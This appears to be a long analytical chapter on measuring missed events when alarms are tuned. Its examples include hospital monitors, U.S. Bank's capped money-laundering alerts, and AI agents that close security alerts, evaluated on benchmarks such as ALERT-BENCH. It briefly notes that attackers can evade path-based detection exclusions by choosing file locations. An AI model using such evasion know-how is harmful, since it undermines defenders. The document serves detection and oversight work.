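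Schubert and colleagues attribute this to how doctors choose whom to test. Doctors usually send a patient with a normal-looking ECG for the invasive test only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease, and a model may learn to treat it as a bad sign. The outcomes in the two groups also differed, which could account for part of the fall. However, models trained on kinds of heart attack that show clearly on an ECG still scored about 0.7, so the later heart events were at least partly predictable. A bank could make the same mistake if it investigated low-scoring accounts only after a tip-off and then trained its software on those cases.

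Missing labels can make a detector look better or worse than it is. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a model with a true sensitivity of 75%. Its apparent sensitivity was 85% when mostly easy cases had labels and 63% when mostly hard cases did. A team therefore can't correct its figures by subtracting a fixed amount.

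Suppression also removes the usual reason for looking at a setting again. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examines nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting cyberattacks. An analyst who gets too many false alarms from a rule can add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising an alert in a particular circumstance. Analysts added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. It made no detectable difference whether another rule covered the same kind of attack. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that people review a rule when it raises alerts, so an exclusion removes the alerts that would lead someone to review it. They counted changes to the rules, not missed attacks, and many of the old exclusions may be sound. But the figures suggest that a team can't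 rely on somebody noticing a bad one.

### Replay on past events

In a replay, the team runs the old and new settings on stored data from known real events. It needs the original readings or logs, because a list of past alarms omits events that raised none. The team then records which events the new setting would miss and how much later it would detect the others. Investigators did this for one event when they simulated flight 801's approach to Guam with the original warning settings.

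Replay is quick and harms nobody, but most of the events a team knows about are ones the old setting caught. If the old setting catches 60% of real events and the new one would catch 95% of those, replay gives a sensitivity of 95%, but the new setting catches only 57% of all events. The team should therefore look for events that came to light in other ways, such as a patient whom a nurse found collapsed or an account the police asked about, and report the results for these separately.

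The recordings also include what people did after the old alarm sounded. If a nurse answered an alarm set at 90% and stopped a patient's oxygen from falling further, a replay with the limit at 85% will count that alarm as unnecessary. A replay of recordings from the higher-limit group in the recovery-room trial would therefore not have revealed the additional long spells of low oxygen that occurred under the lower limit. The simulations of oxygen alarms by Welch and by Lansdowne's team have the same weakness, so they probably overestimate how many alarms a hospital can safely remove.

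Past events may also be a poor guide to future ones. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026) points out that when patterns of transactions change, a fixed threshold can become badly wrong while the standard accuracy measures stay high, because those measures reflect how well a model ranks cases. If all the model's scores drop by the same amount, the ranking is unchanged, but many real events may now fall below the threshold. It is therefore best to choose a threshold using older events and test it on the most recent ones. Testing it on the events used to choose it will make it look better than it is.

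### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new setting is applied to live data while the old setting still controls which alerts people receive. The system lists the alerts that the new setting would have suppressed. Staff investigate these as usual, ideally without knowing which alerts are on the list, so labeling them takes almost no extra work.

The main difficulty is that real events are rare. In the 10,000-interval example, moving from the 5% setting to the 1% setting would suppress about 400 alerts a week, of which only 0.4 would be real on average. After four weeks, there would be a one-in-five chance that the team had seen no real event among them. The team would need between seven and eight weeks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The further move to 0.1% would suppress an average of 1.4 real events a week, so a little over two weeks would give the same chance. A fixed trial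 of a month may therefore be too short for one change but long enough for another.

Shadow running cannot find events that both settings miss. It also depends on staff labelling the alerts correctly. An alert like the ones Target's security team set aside could be recorded as a false alarm that the new setting was right to remove. Staff also still hear all the old alarms during the trial, so the trial can't show whether they would respond better to fewer.

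The labels stop coming once the new setting is in use, but the team can keep some by making random exceptions. Corbin and colleagues studied software that advises doctors not to order a blood test when it can predict the result. If the doctor follows the advice, there is no result to label the prediction with. The predictions that still get labels are mostly the difficult ones, and in simulations this made the software appear up to 20% worse than it was. The researchers proposed withholding the advice at random in a known share of cases. If that share is 5%, each resulting label counts 20 times, because it stands for 20 similar cases. In their simulations, this method's estimates of performance were correct on average.

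A security team could do the same by letting through a random 5% of the alerts that its new setting would suppress. If the setting would suppress 50,000 alerts a month, staff would review 2,500 of them. If they found four real events, the team would estimate about 80 among the 50,000, though with so few found, the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to 200. The team could also use random exceptions to monitor the setting after launch.

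### Below-threshold testing

In below-threshold testing, staff investigate a sample of the cases that nearly raised an alert. The team chooses a range of scores, such as those within 10% of the threshold, and draws cases from it at random. It then mixes them into the ordinary queue so that investigators judge them by the same standards as any other alert. The result is the share of sampled cases that were real problems.

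The share of real events at which the threshold should move depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad, an alert is worth raising when the chance of a real event is more than about 1%. So if clearly more than 1% of the cases just below the threshold are real, the threshold is too high. The team should agree on this figure before it sees the results, because a short-staffed team will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

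A sample with no real events is less reassuring than it sounds. If a share *p* of the suppressed alerts are real, the chance that *n* random ones include no real event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest share that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

This approximation is called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies use it to estimate the highest likely rate of a side effect that no patient in a trial had. For an alarm that suppresses 50,000 alerts a month, it gives these limits:

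| Random suppressed alerts reviewed, none real | Highest share that could be real | Possible misses a month |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | about 2,500 |
| 300 | 1% | about 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 50 |

If a team reviews 300 suppressed alerts and finds no real events, the setting could still be missing as many as 500 real events a month. If the alarm catches 100 a month, its sensitivity could be as low as 17%. Finding one real event among the 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6% of suppressed alerts, or nearly 800 misses a month. The true number may be far lower, but the sample can't rule out misses this high.

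The calculation fails if the sample is not random. Suppose 45,000 of the 50,000 suppressed alerts come from a harmless network scanner, and a fifth of the other 5,000 are real. A reviewer who takes the first 300 in the log may get only scanner alerts, find no real ones, and report a limit of 500 misses a month when there are actually 1,000. Repeated alerts cause a similar error. If the 300 alerts come from only 12 incidents, the team has checked 12 cases, not 300. Even if none of the 12 is real, as many as 22% of the suppressed incidents could be.

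Reviewers can also miss real events. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug trial found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long. If reviewers recognise only half of the real events they see, and they find none in a sample of 300 suppressed alerts, up to 2% of all the suppressed alerts could still be real.

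Of all the cases an alarm suppresses, those just below the threshold usually contain the highest share of real events. They are useful for deciding whether to move the threshold, but extrapolating from them alone will overstate the total number of misses. To estimate the total, a team should also sample cases with lower scores and weight the results from each group by its size. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran used this method to check the software they had written to find exclusions. They drew 15 cases from each of four groups that the software had passed over and scaled up the errors they found. In the largest group, which had 5,861 cases, one error in the sample represented nearly 400 in the group, so they were right to treat the estimate as rough.

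### Seeded events

A seeded event is a realistic test event that a tester puts into the monitored system to see whether the alarm reaches a person. The tester writes down in advance who should receive the alarm and how soon, runs the event without warning the people on duty, and records how far it gets. The test may fail because the detector does not respond, a setting suppresses the alert, software or an AI agent closes it, or the person who receives it does nothing. The other methods mostly test for the first two of these failures. At Massachusetts General, someone could have discovered that the crisis alarm was off, before a patient needed it, by connecting a spare monitor to a device that simulates a lethal heart rhythm.

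The number of events needed depends on the sensitivity that the team wants to demonstrate. If the true sensitivity were only 95%, the chance of detecting 59 out of 59 events would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A perfect score on 59 events is therefore good evidence that sensitivity is above 95%. Quality Digest gives the general formula for a test with no failures:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

Here *C* is the confidence and *R* is the sensitivity to be shown. For 99% sensitivity at 95% confidence, the team needs 299 events without a miss; Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives the same figure. If the detector misses one event, the requirements rise from 59 and 299 to 93 and 473. The team has to count that miss, because discarding it and starting again until there is a clean run of 59 would no longer support the same conclusion.

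The formula assumes that the seeded events are like the real ones, but people tend to invent events that are easy to detect. *AMLNet* (2025) describes a system that generates artificial money-laundering transactions. Of 1,745 suspicious transactions, 84.9% involved unusual volumes of money, compared with an expected 10% to 60% based on guidance from AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency. Only 3.1% involved integration, in which criminals bring laundered money back into the ordinary economy, compared with an expected 5% to 20%. Integration is one of the harder kinds of laundering to detect, so a test using these transactions would probably overestimate a bank's sensitivity.

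Suppose 60% of real attacks are of one easily detected kind, and all 59 seeded events are of that kind too. If the detector catches all 59, the result supports a sensitivity above 95% for the easy attacks but gives no information about the other 40%. If it misses all of those, its overall sensitivity could be as low as 57%. Planting the same event 59 times is even less informative, because a fixed rule that catches it once will probably catch it every time.

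The tester's choice of events can also change the result a good deal. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) describes planting several patterns of money laundering in artificial data. With the better versions of the detector, about 70% of alerts pointed to laundering accounts, except when the pattern used "existing mules" (people whose accounts criminals use to move money). This measures precision, but sensitivity can vary between patterns in the same way.

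It helps to base seeded events on real incidents, including those at other organisations, and to include weak signals as well as obvious ones. Someone who did not choose the settings should write the events. In security, that person should also try to get past the exclusions. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that an attacker with no special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions based on file paths just by choosing a file's name or location. A tester can put a harmless program at one of those paths and see whether anyone receives an alert.

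### U.S. Bank's below-threshold tests

U.S. Bank ran below-threshold tests for about five years, learned from them that it was missing suspicious transactions, and then stopped testing. American banks must watch for signs of money laundering and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. The fullest account is the *Statement of Facts* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The bank's parent company accepted it as accurate in a 2018 agreement that deferred the company's prosecution.

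In 2004, the bank began using monitoring software called SearchSpace. One part scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set it to raise a fixed number of alerts instead of one for every score above a chosen level. Over the next five years, the bank grew but reduced this number from 1,500 a month to 500. The bank also had 22 rules, called queries, that looked for particular signs of suspicious activity, and it capped alerts from the six rules that usually produced the most.

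As early as 2005, staff had described the limits as "increasingly based on staffing levels." The bank had only 25 to 30 investigators for much of the period. In 2012, with more than $340 billion in assets, it had 32 investigators according to prosecutors, or 30 according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018).

From at least 2007, staff investigated small samples of cases just below the limits on several queries. By October 2009 they had tested 47 cases that fell less than 10% short of the threshold, and 17 of them led to a suspicious activity report. The bank's anti-money-laundering officer put this at 26% in a memo to the chief compliance officer, although 17 out of 47 is 36%. With such a small sample, the true share could have been anywhere from about 24% to 50%, but even 24% would have been a strong reason to investigate more cases. The officer warned that a regulator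 could easily argue for doing so and that his staff were "stretched dangerously thin". He received no answer, so he sent a similar memo in April 2010. Several months later, the bank hired two more investigators.

The results did not improve. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests reported that over the past year, between 30% and 80% of the cases tested had led to a report, depending on the query. FinCEN gives the average as 50%. By the cost rule, leaving cases uninvestigated when 30% are reportable makes sense only if a missed report is less than 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary investigation. At 80%, a missed report would have to be less than a quarter as bad. A bank probably could not defend either ratio to its regulator.

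The committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them but did not have enough investigators. In about April 2012, the bank ended the tests instead. According to the minutes, it did so because a "majority" of the customers concerned would eventually rise above the threshold and be reviewed anyway. The employee behind this argument acknowledged that it came from a small sample in which fewer than half had risen above the threshold. The argument also left out how long the bank would take to review those who did. The bank later admitted that it ended the tests mainly because they kept finding suspicious activity that it lacked the resources to address.

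A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived that July and ordered an end to the monthly limit on scored alerts. In February 2013, staff replaced it with fixed score thresholds chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month, as before. The caps on queries remained until 2014. The bank also had a rule that a query could not raise a new alert on an account within 90 days of the last one, even if that alert had led to a report. FinCEN says a review of three queries in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

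The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), discovered the limits in 2014, and the bank's senior managers then hired a consultant. The consultant found unexplained activity in 26 of 68 accounts (38%) below the limits on queries and in 21 of 97 accounts (22%) below the limit on scored alerts, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Complaint* (2018). The consultant also estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more reports between April 2006 and December 2008 if it had kept the monthly limit at 1,000 instead of cutting it to 500.

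Under a 2015 settlement with the OCC, the bank reviewed past transactions without the old restrictions. The review produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 late reports on transactions worth $719 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the reports, covering more than $318 million, to alert suppression. Another 431 concerned money transfers through Western Union, many by people who were not the bank's customers. The bank had never put non-customers' transfers through its monitoring software, so those transfers had no scores and could not have appeared in a below-threshold test.

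Only about 9% of the alerts from this review led to a report, a much lower share than in the below-threshold tests. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the review covered more kinds of transactions, but cases just below a limit are also likely to be more suspicious than those further down. Applying the 50% average to all 24,179 alerts would have predicted about 12,000 reports. However, the review mostly covered six-month periods, and the limits had been in place for at least five years, so the bank must have missed many more reports than it later filed. How much crime it missed is unknown, because a report records a suspicion and not a proven offence.

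In February 2018, FinCEN fined the bank $185 million. The bank had to pay $70 million of this to the Treasury, on top of the $528 million its parent company owed under the agreement with prosecutors. In 2020, FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine $450,000. He had been the bank's chief operational risk officer, and subordinates and regulators had warned him about the caps.

### Who runs the test and who may stop it

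The same U.S. Bank employee managed the monitoring software, ran the below-threshold tests and wrote the committee's minutes. He left the real reason for ending the tests out of the minutes, partly to protect himself and his supervisor. The OCC had asked for an independent check of the software, but he prepared it himself. He then asked a colleague to sign it, assuring him that he was "not making any representation that you are validating anything".

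An independent tester would have made this harder to hide, but the bank's own tests had already found the problem. Staff reported the results accurately enough, and their managers did not act on them. The compliance managers could also end the tests, even though the results were evidence that those managers had not provided enough staff. An independent party therefore has to decide when a test stops, as well as run it.

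Someone outside the team that manages the alarm should draw the samples and write the seeded events. Before the test, a senior person who is answerable for missed events, such as a hospital's medical director or a bank's chief risk officer, should agree in writing on what result would require a lower threshold or more staff. The tester should send the results to that person, the organisation's auditors and the alarm team at the same time. Nobody whose budget or workload depends on the results should be able to cancel the test. If the senior person wants to end it, they should give a written reason that includes the latest results, so that readers can see what the organisation has chosen to stop measuring.

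The tester should also repeat the test after any change meant to fix the problem. In February 2013, U.S. Bank could say that it had removed its monthly limit on alerts, but its software still raised about 500 a month. A new sample from just below the thresholds would have shown whether the bank was still missing the same kinds of transactions.

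## When an AI agent decides which alerts to close

U.S. Bank capped its alerts because it had too few people to investigate them. A security operations centre with the same problem can now give its alerts to an AI agent, which investigates each one and either closes it or passes it to an analyst. Nobody sees a closed alert, so every wrong closure is a missed warning, and closing alerts is therefore a way of tuning down. It is harder to inspect than a threshold, which anyone can look up, because the agent judges each alert separately. The agent's overall effect becomes visible only when somebody checks a sample of the alerts it closed.

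If each attack raises one alert, the share of attacks that analysts hear about is:

overall sensitivity = detector's sensitivity × (1 − agent's miss rate)

A detector that catches 99% of attacks, followed by an agent that wrongly closes 40% of the real alerts, leaves analysts with 59%.

### How an agent triages an alert

Suppose an alert reports that an employee's account has logged in from a country where she has never worked. A typical agent handles it in five steps:

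1. It reads the alert, which names the rule that fired, the account, the machine and the time.
2. It chooses what to investigate. In the system that Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, built, one agent assigns each alert to one or more of seven set procedures. The procedure for impossible travel checks whether two log-ins were more than 500 miles apart and too close in time for anyone to make the journey.
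3. It searches the company's records for related activity, such as the account's other log-ins, recent alerts on the same laptop and the employee's job.
4. It weighs the results and may search again.
5. It gives a verdict with a written reason and often a confidence score. Software then closes the alert or sends it to an analyst.

A fixed detector examines the same data every time, but an agent chooses its evidence in the second and third steps. If it searches the wrong hour or the wrong machine, it may find nothing, even during an attack.

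### Five common designs on the same alerts

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, to test this kind of searching. They replayed four days of recorded network activity, including an attack with several stages, through Wazuh, an open-source system that collects security logs and raises alerts. They drew 1,247 alerts from the results, 225 of which came from the attack. Each agent started with a single alert and had to search the logs for any further information. All the agents used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and the same search tools.

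The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent's work. Some of the counts below follow from the rates and totals they published.

| Design | How it works | Attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
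| ReAct | Uses each search result to choose the next search | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then asks and answers its own checking questions | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

The simplest design missed the fewest attacks. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and missed the most.

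Missing 40% of attack alerts does not mean missing 40% of attacks. All 225 alerts came from one campaign, and even the worst design passed 67 of them to an analyst, who would probably have noticed that something was wrong. The same miss rate would be far more dangerous if an intruder set off only one or two alerts.

### Why the agents closed real alerts

Many of the wrong closures followed searches that found nothing. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record and 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. A search can come back empty because nothing happened or because the agent looked in the wrong place, and none of the five designs had a step for checking which was the case.

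According to the published totals, agents across the five designs closed 1,148 alerts after their searches found no records, and 211 of those alerts (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so closing an alert because the searches were empty was no safer than closing one at random.

ReAct found no records more often than Direct-Prompt did, which explains part of the gap between them. Some attack alerts may have been harder, leading to both empty searches and wrong verdicts, but the two performed about equally well on the 120 attack alerts for which both found records. ReAct passed on 79 of these, and Direct-Prompt passed on 85.

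An agent made more errors after being asked to review its own work. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 errors and turning 79 correct decisions into errors. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 errors and introduced 132. With Self-Refine, the new errors were mostly harmless alerts passed on to analysts, which rose from 8 to 65 and took some time to check. With Chain-of-Verification, the agent reversed correct detections, and the number of attack alerts it passed on fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent had found no new record since its first decision, so it was mostly reinterpreting the same evidence.

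The agents also put no more effort into alerts they closed than into alerts they passed on, even though only closing ends the investigation. Four of the five designs found fewer records before closing an alert than before passing one on.

Different designs missed different attacks, and only 26 of the 225 attack alerts were missed by all five. A team that ran all five and sent analysts every alert flagged by at least one would have caught 88% of the attack alerts, but it would also have sent them 143 harmless ones.

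### The redesign, and what made it better

Tsegai's team then built AIDA, a system that divides the work among several agents. An investigator searches the logs and proposes a verdict. A challenger, which sees the evidence but not the investigator's reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps. A judge then decides or orders another round of searching. It is instructed to require stronger evidence for closing an alert than for passing it to analysts. On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts (7) and passed 18.4% of all alerts (230) to analysts. Only 12 of those 230 were harmless.

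The challenger and judge don't seem to be why the system missed so few attack alerts. All 31 times the judge overruled the investigator, it correctly closed an alert that the investigator would have escalated, so it never stopped the investigator from closing an attack alert. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack, the investigator alone and the full system each missed four attack alerts. The investigator alone escalated five harmless alerts, and the full system escalated one.

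Most of the gain must therefore have come from the investigator, whose instructions address the failures the researchers had found. The instructions describe closing an alert as the riskier decision, tell the agent to try other searches when one comes back empty, and warn that the alert itself may be the only evidence of a simple scan. A team can copy such instructions at low cost, since the full system cost about 11 cents and took 13 seconds per alert, and the investigator alone used less than a fifth as much text.

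There is good reason to doubt that AIDA's 3.1% miss rate would hold elsewhere. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless alerts in the sample. Passing on every alert from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts, two fewer than AIDA, and sent analysts nothing harmless. A team couldn't have known in advance that the rules would separate the alerts so well, and real web servers routinely produce the same errors when no attack is under way. But the test mostly measured whether an agent could recognise one noisy kind of scanning. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts from other activity, including one of the two in which the attacker gained greater privileges on a machine. Three of its seven misses were alerts whose log lines each matched one from harmless activity in everything but the time and process number.

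The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. When they tested it unchanged on a different recorded scenario with a wider range of attacks, it missed one of 20 attack alerts. This is encouraging, but with so few attack alerts the true miss rate could be over 20%.

The miss rate also depends heavily on the model. The researchers reran the 300 alerts with other models in AIDA. Gemma4 31B missed no attack alerts but forwarded 31 harmless ones, while GPT-OSS 120B missed 39% of the attack alerts and the small Llama 3.1 8B missed 91%. A team that changes its agent's model has in effect changed its alarm settings, so it should measure the misses again.

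### What other studies found

Agents do much better when they get more help finding evidence. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) gave four models only the text of an alert and an overview of the data, and none of them recognised any malicious cases. When the models could choose from a list of ready-made queries before deciding, they recognised between 81% and 100% of malicious cases and wrongly called only 2 of 400 harmless cases malicious.

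*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave each agent the recording of network traffic behind the alert. Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised all 50 attack alerts in one set, and GPT-5 recognised 48. In a second set with only five attack alerts, each model missed one. These models are newer than GPT-4.1, which probably accounts for some of the difference from ALERT-BENCH. They also didn't have to find the right file, which someone has to do in a real SOC and which is the step at which the ALERT-BENCH agents most often failed.

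Most of these studies count alerts, but Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, counted whole attacks and treated one as lost only if the agent closed every alert about it. The study used a simulation of a very large company's systems, with 26 types of attack. Language models removed 90% of the false positives they saw but also lost between 31% and 44% of the attacks. Losing that share of attacks is more serious than losing the same share of alerts, because analysts would have heard nothing about those attacks.

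Canale got much better results by limiting in advance what the model could close. The highest-risk alerts went straight to analysts, and the model, Gemini 4, could close others only when it was at least 90% confident. Under this policy, 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model concluded. The model decided the remaining 25 attacks and erased none, though the true rate could still be as high as 11% by the method used for below-threshold samples. In three new simulations, it erased four attacks. The complete system found only about 60% of all attacks, and 17% of attacks of types not used to tune it. In the first simulations, all the missed attacks were lost before they reached the model, so a careful agent can't make up for weak detectors.

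Some published results leave out the share of real alerts missed. Wei and colleagues report that dividing the work among several agents cut the false-positive rate from 24.9% to 14.2%, but their main results don't include a miss rate. They give an F1 score of 0.78 for alerts needing action. A buyer would also need the miss rate, because that score would fit a system that missed 2% of those alerts and raised many false alarms, or one that missed 31% and raised few.

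### When an agent learns from its own closures

An agent that knows how past alerts turned out should make better decisions, and several designs supply this history. Elastic, a security software company, has published the design its own security team uses. Before reaching a verdict, the agents read how analysts closed cases from the same detection rule over the past 30 days. Elastic gives the example of a rule that has fired 50 times with 48 false positives. Elastic instructs its agents that the analyst's recorded reason for closing a case "should be seen as the truth".

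Analysts still close the cases, but Elastic gives them a button marked "Close Case: AI Correct" that fills in the notes and closes the case in one click. If a hurried analyst clicks it on a wrong verdict, the case history will show the mistake as a confirmed success, and the agents will read it next time. Elastic also gives analysts a field for reporting errors and has one agent look for patterns in past mistakes, which should help when somebody notices the mistake.

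Elastic reports that its agents' accuracy rose from 60% to 92%. Accuracy here means how often the agent's verdict matched the analyst's reason for closing the case, so it does not measure how many attacks both missed.

The feedback can go wrong when nobody checks what the agent closes. Suppose a rule raises 100 alerts a month, of which 10 are real. The agent uses its searches and the share of last month's alerts recorded as real to estimate the chance that each alert is an attack. It passes alerts with more than a 10% chance to analysts and closes the rest. The analysts correctly label the alerts they receive, and the record lists the closed ones as harmless. In the first month, the agent uses the true share of 10%.

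The outcome depends on how strong the evidence is. As in the earlier examples, the evidence follows one bell curve for harmless alerts and another for real ones. The centres of the curves are two standard deviations apart when the evidence is strong and one apart when it is weak.

| Month | Attacks caught, strong evidence | Attacks caught, weak evidence | Verdicts matching the record, weak evidence |
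|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 of 10 | 6.9 of 10 | 72% |
| 2 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 83% |
| 3 | 8.1 | 4.3 | 89% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 3.5 | 93% |
| 6 | 8.1 | 1.8 | 97% |
| 8 | 8.1 | 0.3 | nearly 100% |

When the evidence is weak, the agent misses three attacks in the first month. The record then shows that only 7% of alerts were real, so the agent demands stronger evidence in the second month and misses more attacks. After eight months it catches almost none. Its verdicts match the record more closely over time, so a manager who watched only the rate of agreement would think the agent was improving. When the evidence is strong, the same loop does little harm.

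Real agents don't combine evidence this neatly, and some missed attacks are discovered later, which corrects the record. But a fairly clear remedy is for the history to list a closed alert as harmless only if a person has investigated it, and as unknown otherwise. Random checks of closed alerts can then supply the missing labels.

Older filters had the same weakness. *APHRODITE*, an academic design for reducing false alarms, treats an alert as a false positive if nobody responds within a set time. If staff were too busy to read their alerts one night, such a filter would mark a real attack as a false positive and learn to discard similar alerts.

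In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) tried to guard against this drift at a large company's SOC. Their system writes triage instructions from analysts' past decisions and accepts a version only if it catches every known threat in a set of 100 past alerts. If no version does, people keep triaging the alerts. The design also calls for spot checks of closed alerts, and if these find even one missed threat, the system starts again from recent data.

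The researchers tested the instructions on 150 later alerts of each of four kinds. The agent caught every threat in three kinds and 81% of those in the fourth. Rival methods that also rewrite their own instructions caught between 49% and 58% there. So a perfect record on old alerts did not guarantee one on new alerts, and one of the four learning sets was too small to support such a guarantee. It contained only eight threats, and an agent that catches 69% of threats on average would catch all eight about one time in twenty. The labels came from analysts' everyday decisions, so an attack that an analyst had wrongly closed counted as harmless.

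### Whether agents make tuning unnecessary

Some vendors argue that security teams no longer need to tune their detectors so tightly. The fullest case is in *"Just Tune Your Detections" Misses What's Actually Changing* by Barros (2026), who works for Prophet Security, a company that sells AI agents for investigating alerts. Barros argues that teams made their detectors strict because people could read only a limited number of alerts, even though every reduction in false alarms risked missing more attacks. Since an agent can investigate far more alerts than people can and gather evidence from many systems, Barros concludes that detectors can be noisy and sensitive, and the agent can sort out which signals are real.

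The reasoning is sound if the agent misses few attacks. If analysts act on 90% of the real alerts at the 1% setting of the detector described earlier, which scores 10,000 intervals a week, they deal with about 86% of attacks. Moving to the 5% setting and giving all of its roughly 510 weekly alerts to an agent does better only if the agent wrongly closes fewer than about 14% of the real ones, even if analysts then act on everything it passes on. AIDA would meet that standard if its ALERT-BENCH results carried over, but the five common designs would not, nor would Canale's models without the policy that restrained them.

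Raising the detector's threshold also reduces false alarms and costs nothing to run, so it is a useful baseline for judging an agent. With AIDA's error rates, analysts would get about six false alarms a week and be alerted to 96% of attacks. Raising the threshold until only six false alarms a week remained would alert them to 77%. With Direct-Prompt's error rates, they would get one false alarm every two weeks and be alerted to 59% of attacks, against 53% for a threshold that produced equally few false alarms. An agent that adds new evidence improves detection, but a poor one does little more than a higher threshold would, at greater expense. The comparison assumes that the agent's errors are unrelated to the detector's score for each alert, which probably overstates the agent's advantage.

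Investigating more alerts can reduce the number of attacks stopped. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a system in which reviewers correctly recognise 90% of real attacks. The system stopped 97.1% of attacks when there were enough reviewers for 12% of alerts, but only 88.5% when they reviewed every alert, because their mistakes could then affect any of them. Reviewing every alert also cut false alarms about twentyfold. The figures imply that the modelled system acts on any alert nobody reviews. That fits automatic blocking better than a queue that analysts may never finish. Still, any reviewer who can close alerts, whether a person or an AI agent, can close a real one by mistake.

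Vendors often leave out the miss rate, the most important figure here. UnderDefense's *AI SOC in 500 Real Incidents* (2026) reports that the company's system closes over 95% of investigations automatically. An agent that closed every investigation would score 100% on this measure, however many real threats it missed.

Someone also still has to choose a threshold when an agent handles the alerts. In Canale's tests, the model could at first close an alert when it was 70% confident that the alert was harmless, and the stricter policy raised this to 90%. Cost remains a limit too. At 11 cents an alert, investigating 20,000 alerts a day with AIDA would cost about $800,000 a year.

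Barros is right that teams have often tuned alerts down too far because they lacked staff, as U.S. Bank did. A team with a good agent can reasonably lower its thresholds, but the team should first measure how many real alerts the agent closes. How far the agent may act alone is a separate decision about permissions.

### Filters for hospital alarms

Hospitals have similar tools, machine-learning filters that examine the signals around a monitor alarm and decide whether it is real. The filters have seconds to decide and usually can't gather more evidence. Their performance ranges from no better than guessing to very good.

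Van de Ruit (2025), in the Delft University of Technology thesis *Reduction of Clinical Alarms in the Paediatric Intensive Care Unit*, tried to build a system for a children's hospital in Rotterdam that would separate alarms that needed action from those that did not. The best version had a sensitivity between 0.36 and 0.49, so it would have dismissed more than half of the alarms that needed action. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of alarm, was about 0.50, which is what random guessing would achieve.

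Van de Ruit judged the filter unsuitable for clinical use because it had learned from only 26 patients, the labels came from records long after the event, and the data did not include what a nurse would know about the child. In interviews, nurses also said that an alarm needing no action can still be a useful early warning. The task may have been partly impossible, since whether an alarm needs action depends on more than the vital signs.

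Deciding whether a heart-rhythm alarm is true is an easier task, because experts can check the recorded trace. Several groups have used alarms from PhysioNet, a public collection of medical recordings. Ramachandran (2026), in *SigmaMedStat*, tested a filter on 498 of them, using only the 60 seconds before each alarm. It dismissed 85% of the false alarms but also 65 of the 158 true ones, partly because it dismissed any alarm it rated less than 50% likely to be true. That threshold treats missing a true alarm as no worse than letting a false one through.

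Letting the filter act only when it was confident would not have solved this, because it was more than 80% confident in 85 of its 117 errors of either kind. A rule like Canale's relies partly on the model's own confidence, so it is less reliable when the model is often confident in its errors.

The best recent results are on VTaC, a PhysioNet collection of 5,037 ventricular tachycardia alarms, 71% of which were false. The best version in *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (2026) let through about 96% of the true alarms, and about a quarter of all the alarms it let through were false.

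Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, gave the filter a third choice, leaving a doubtful alarm for review. On a standard test set of 137 true alarms and 345 false ones, it suppressed 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the true ones (one to three in each of three runs). The test used recorded alarms, and nobody has yet tried the filter at a bedside. It is also unknown how quickly staff would review the doubtful alarms.

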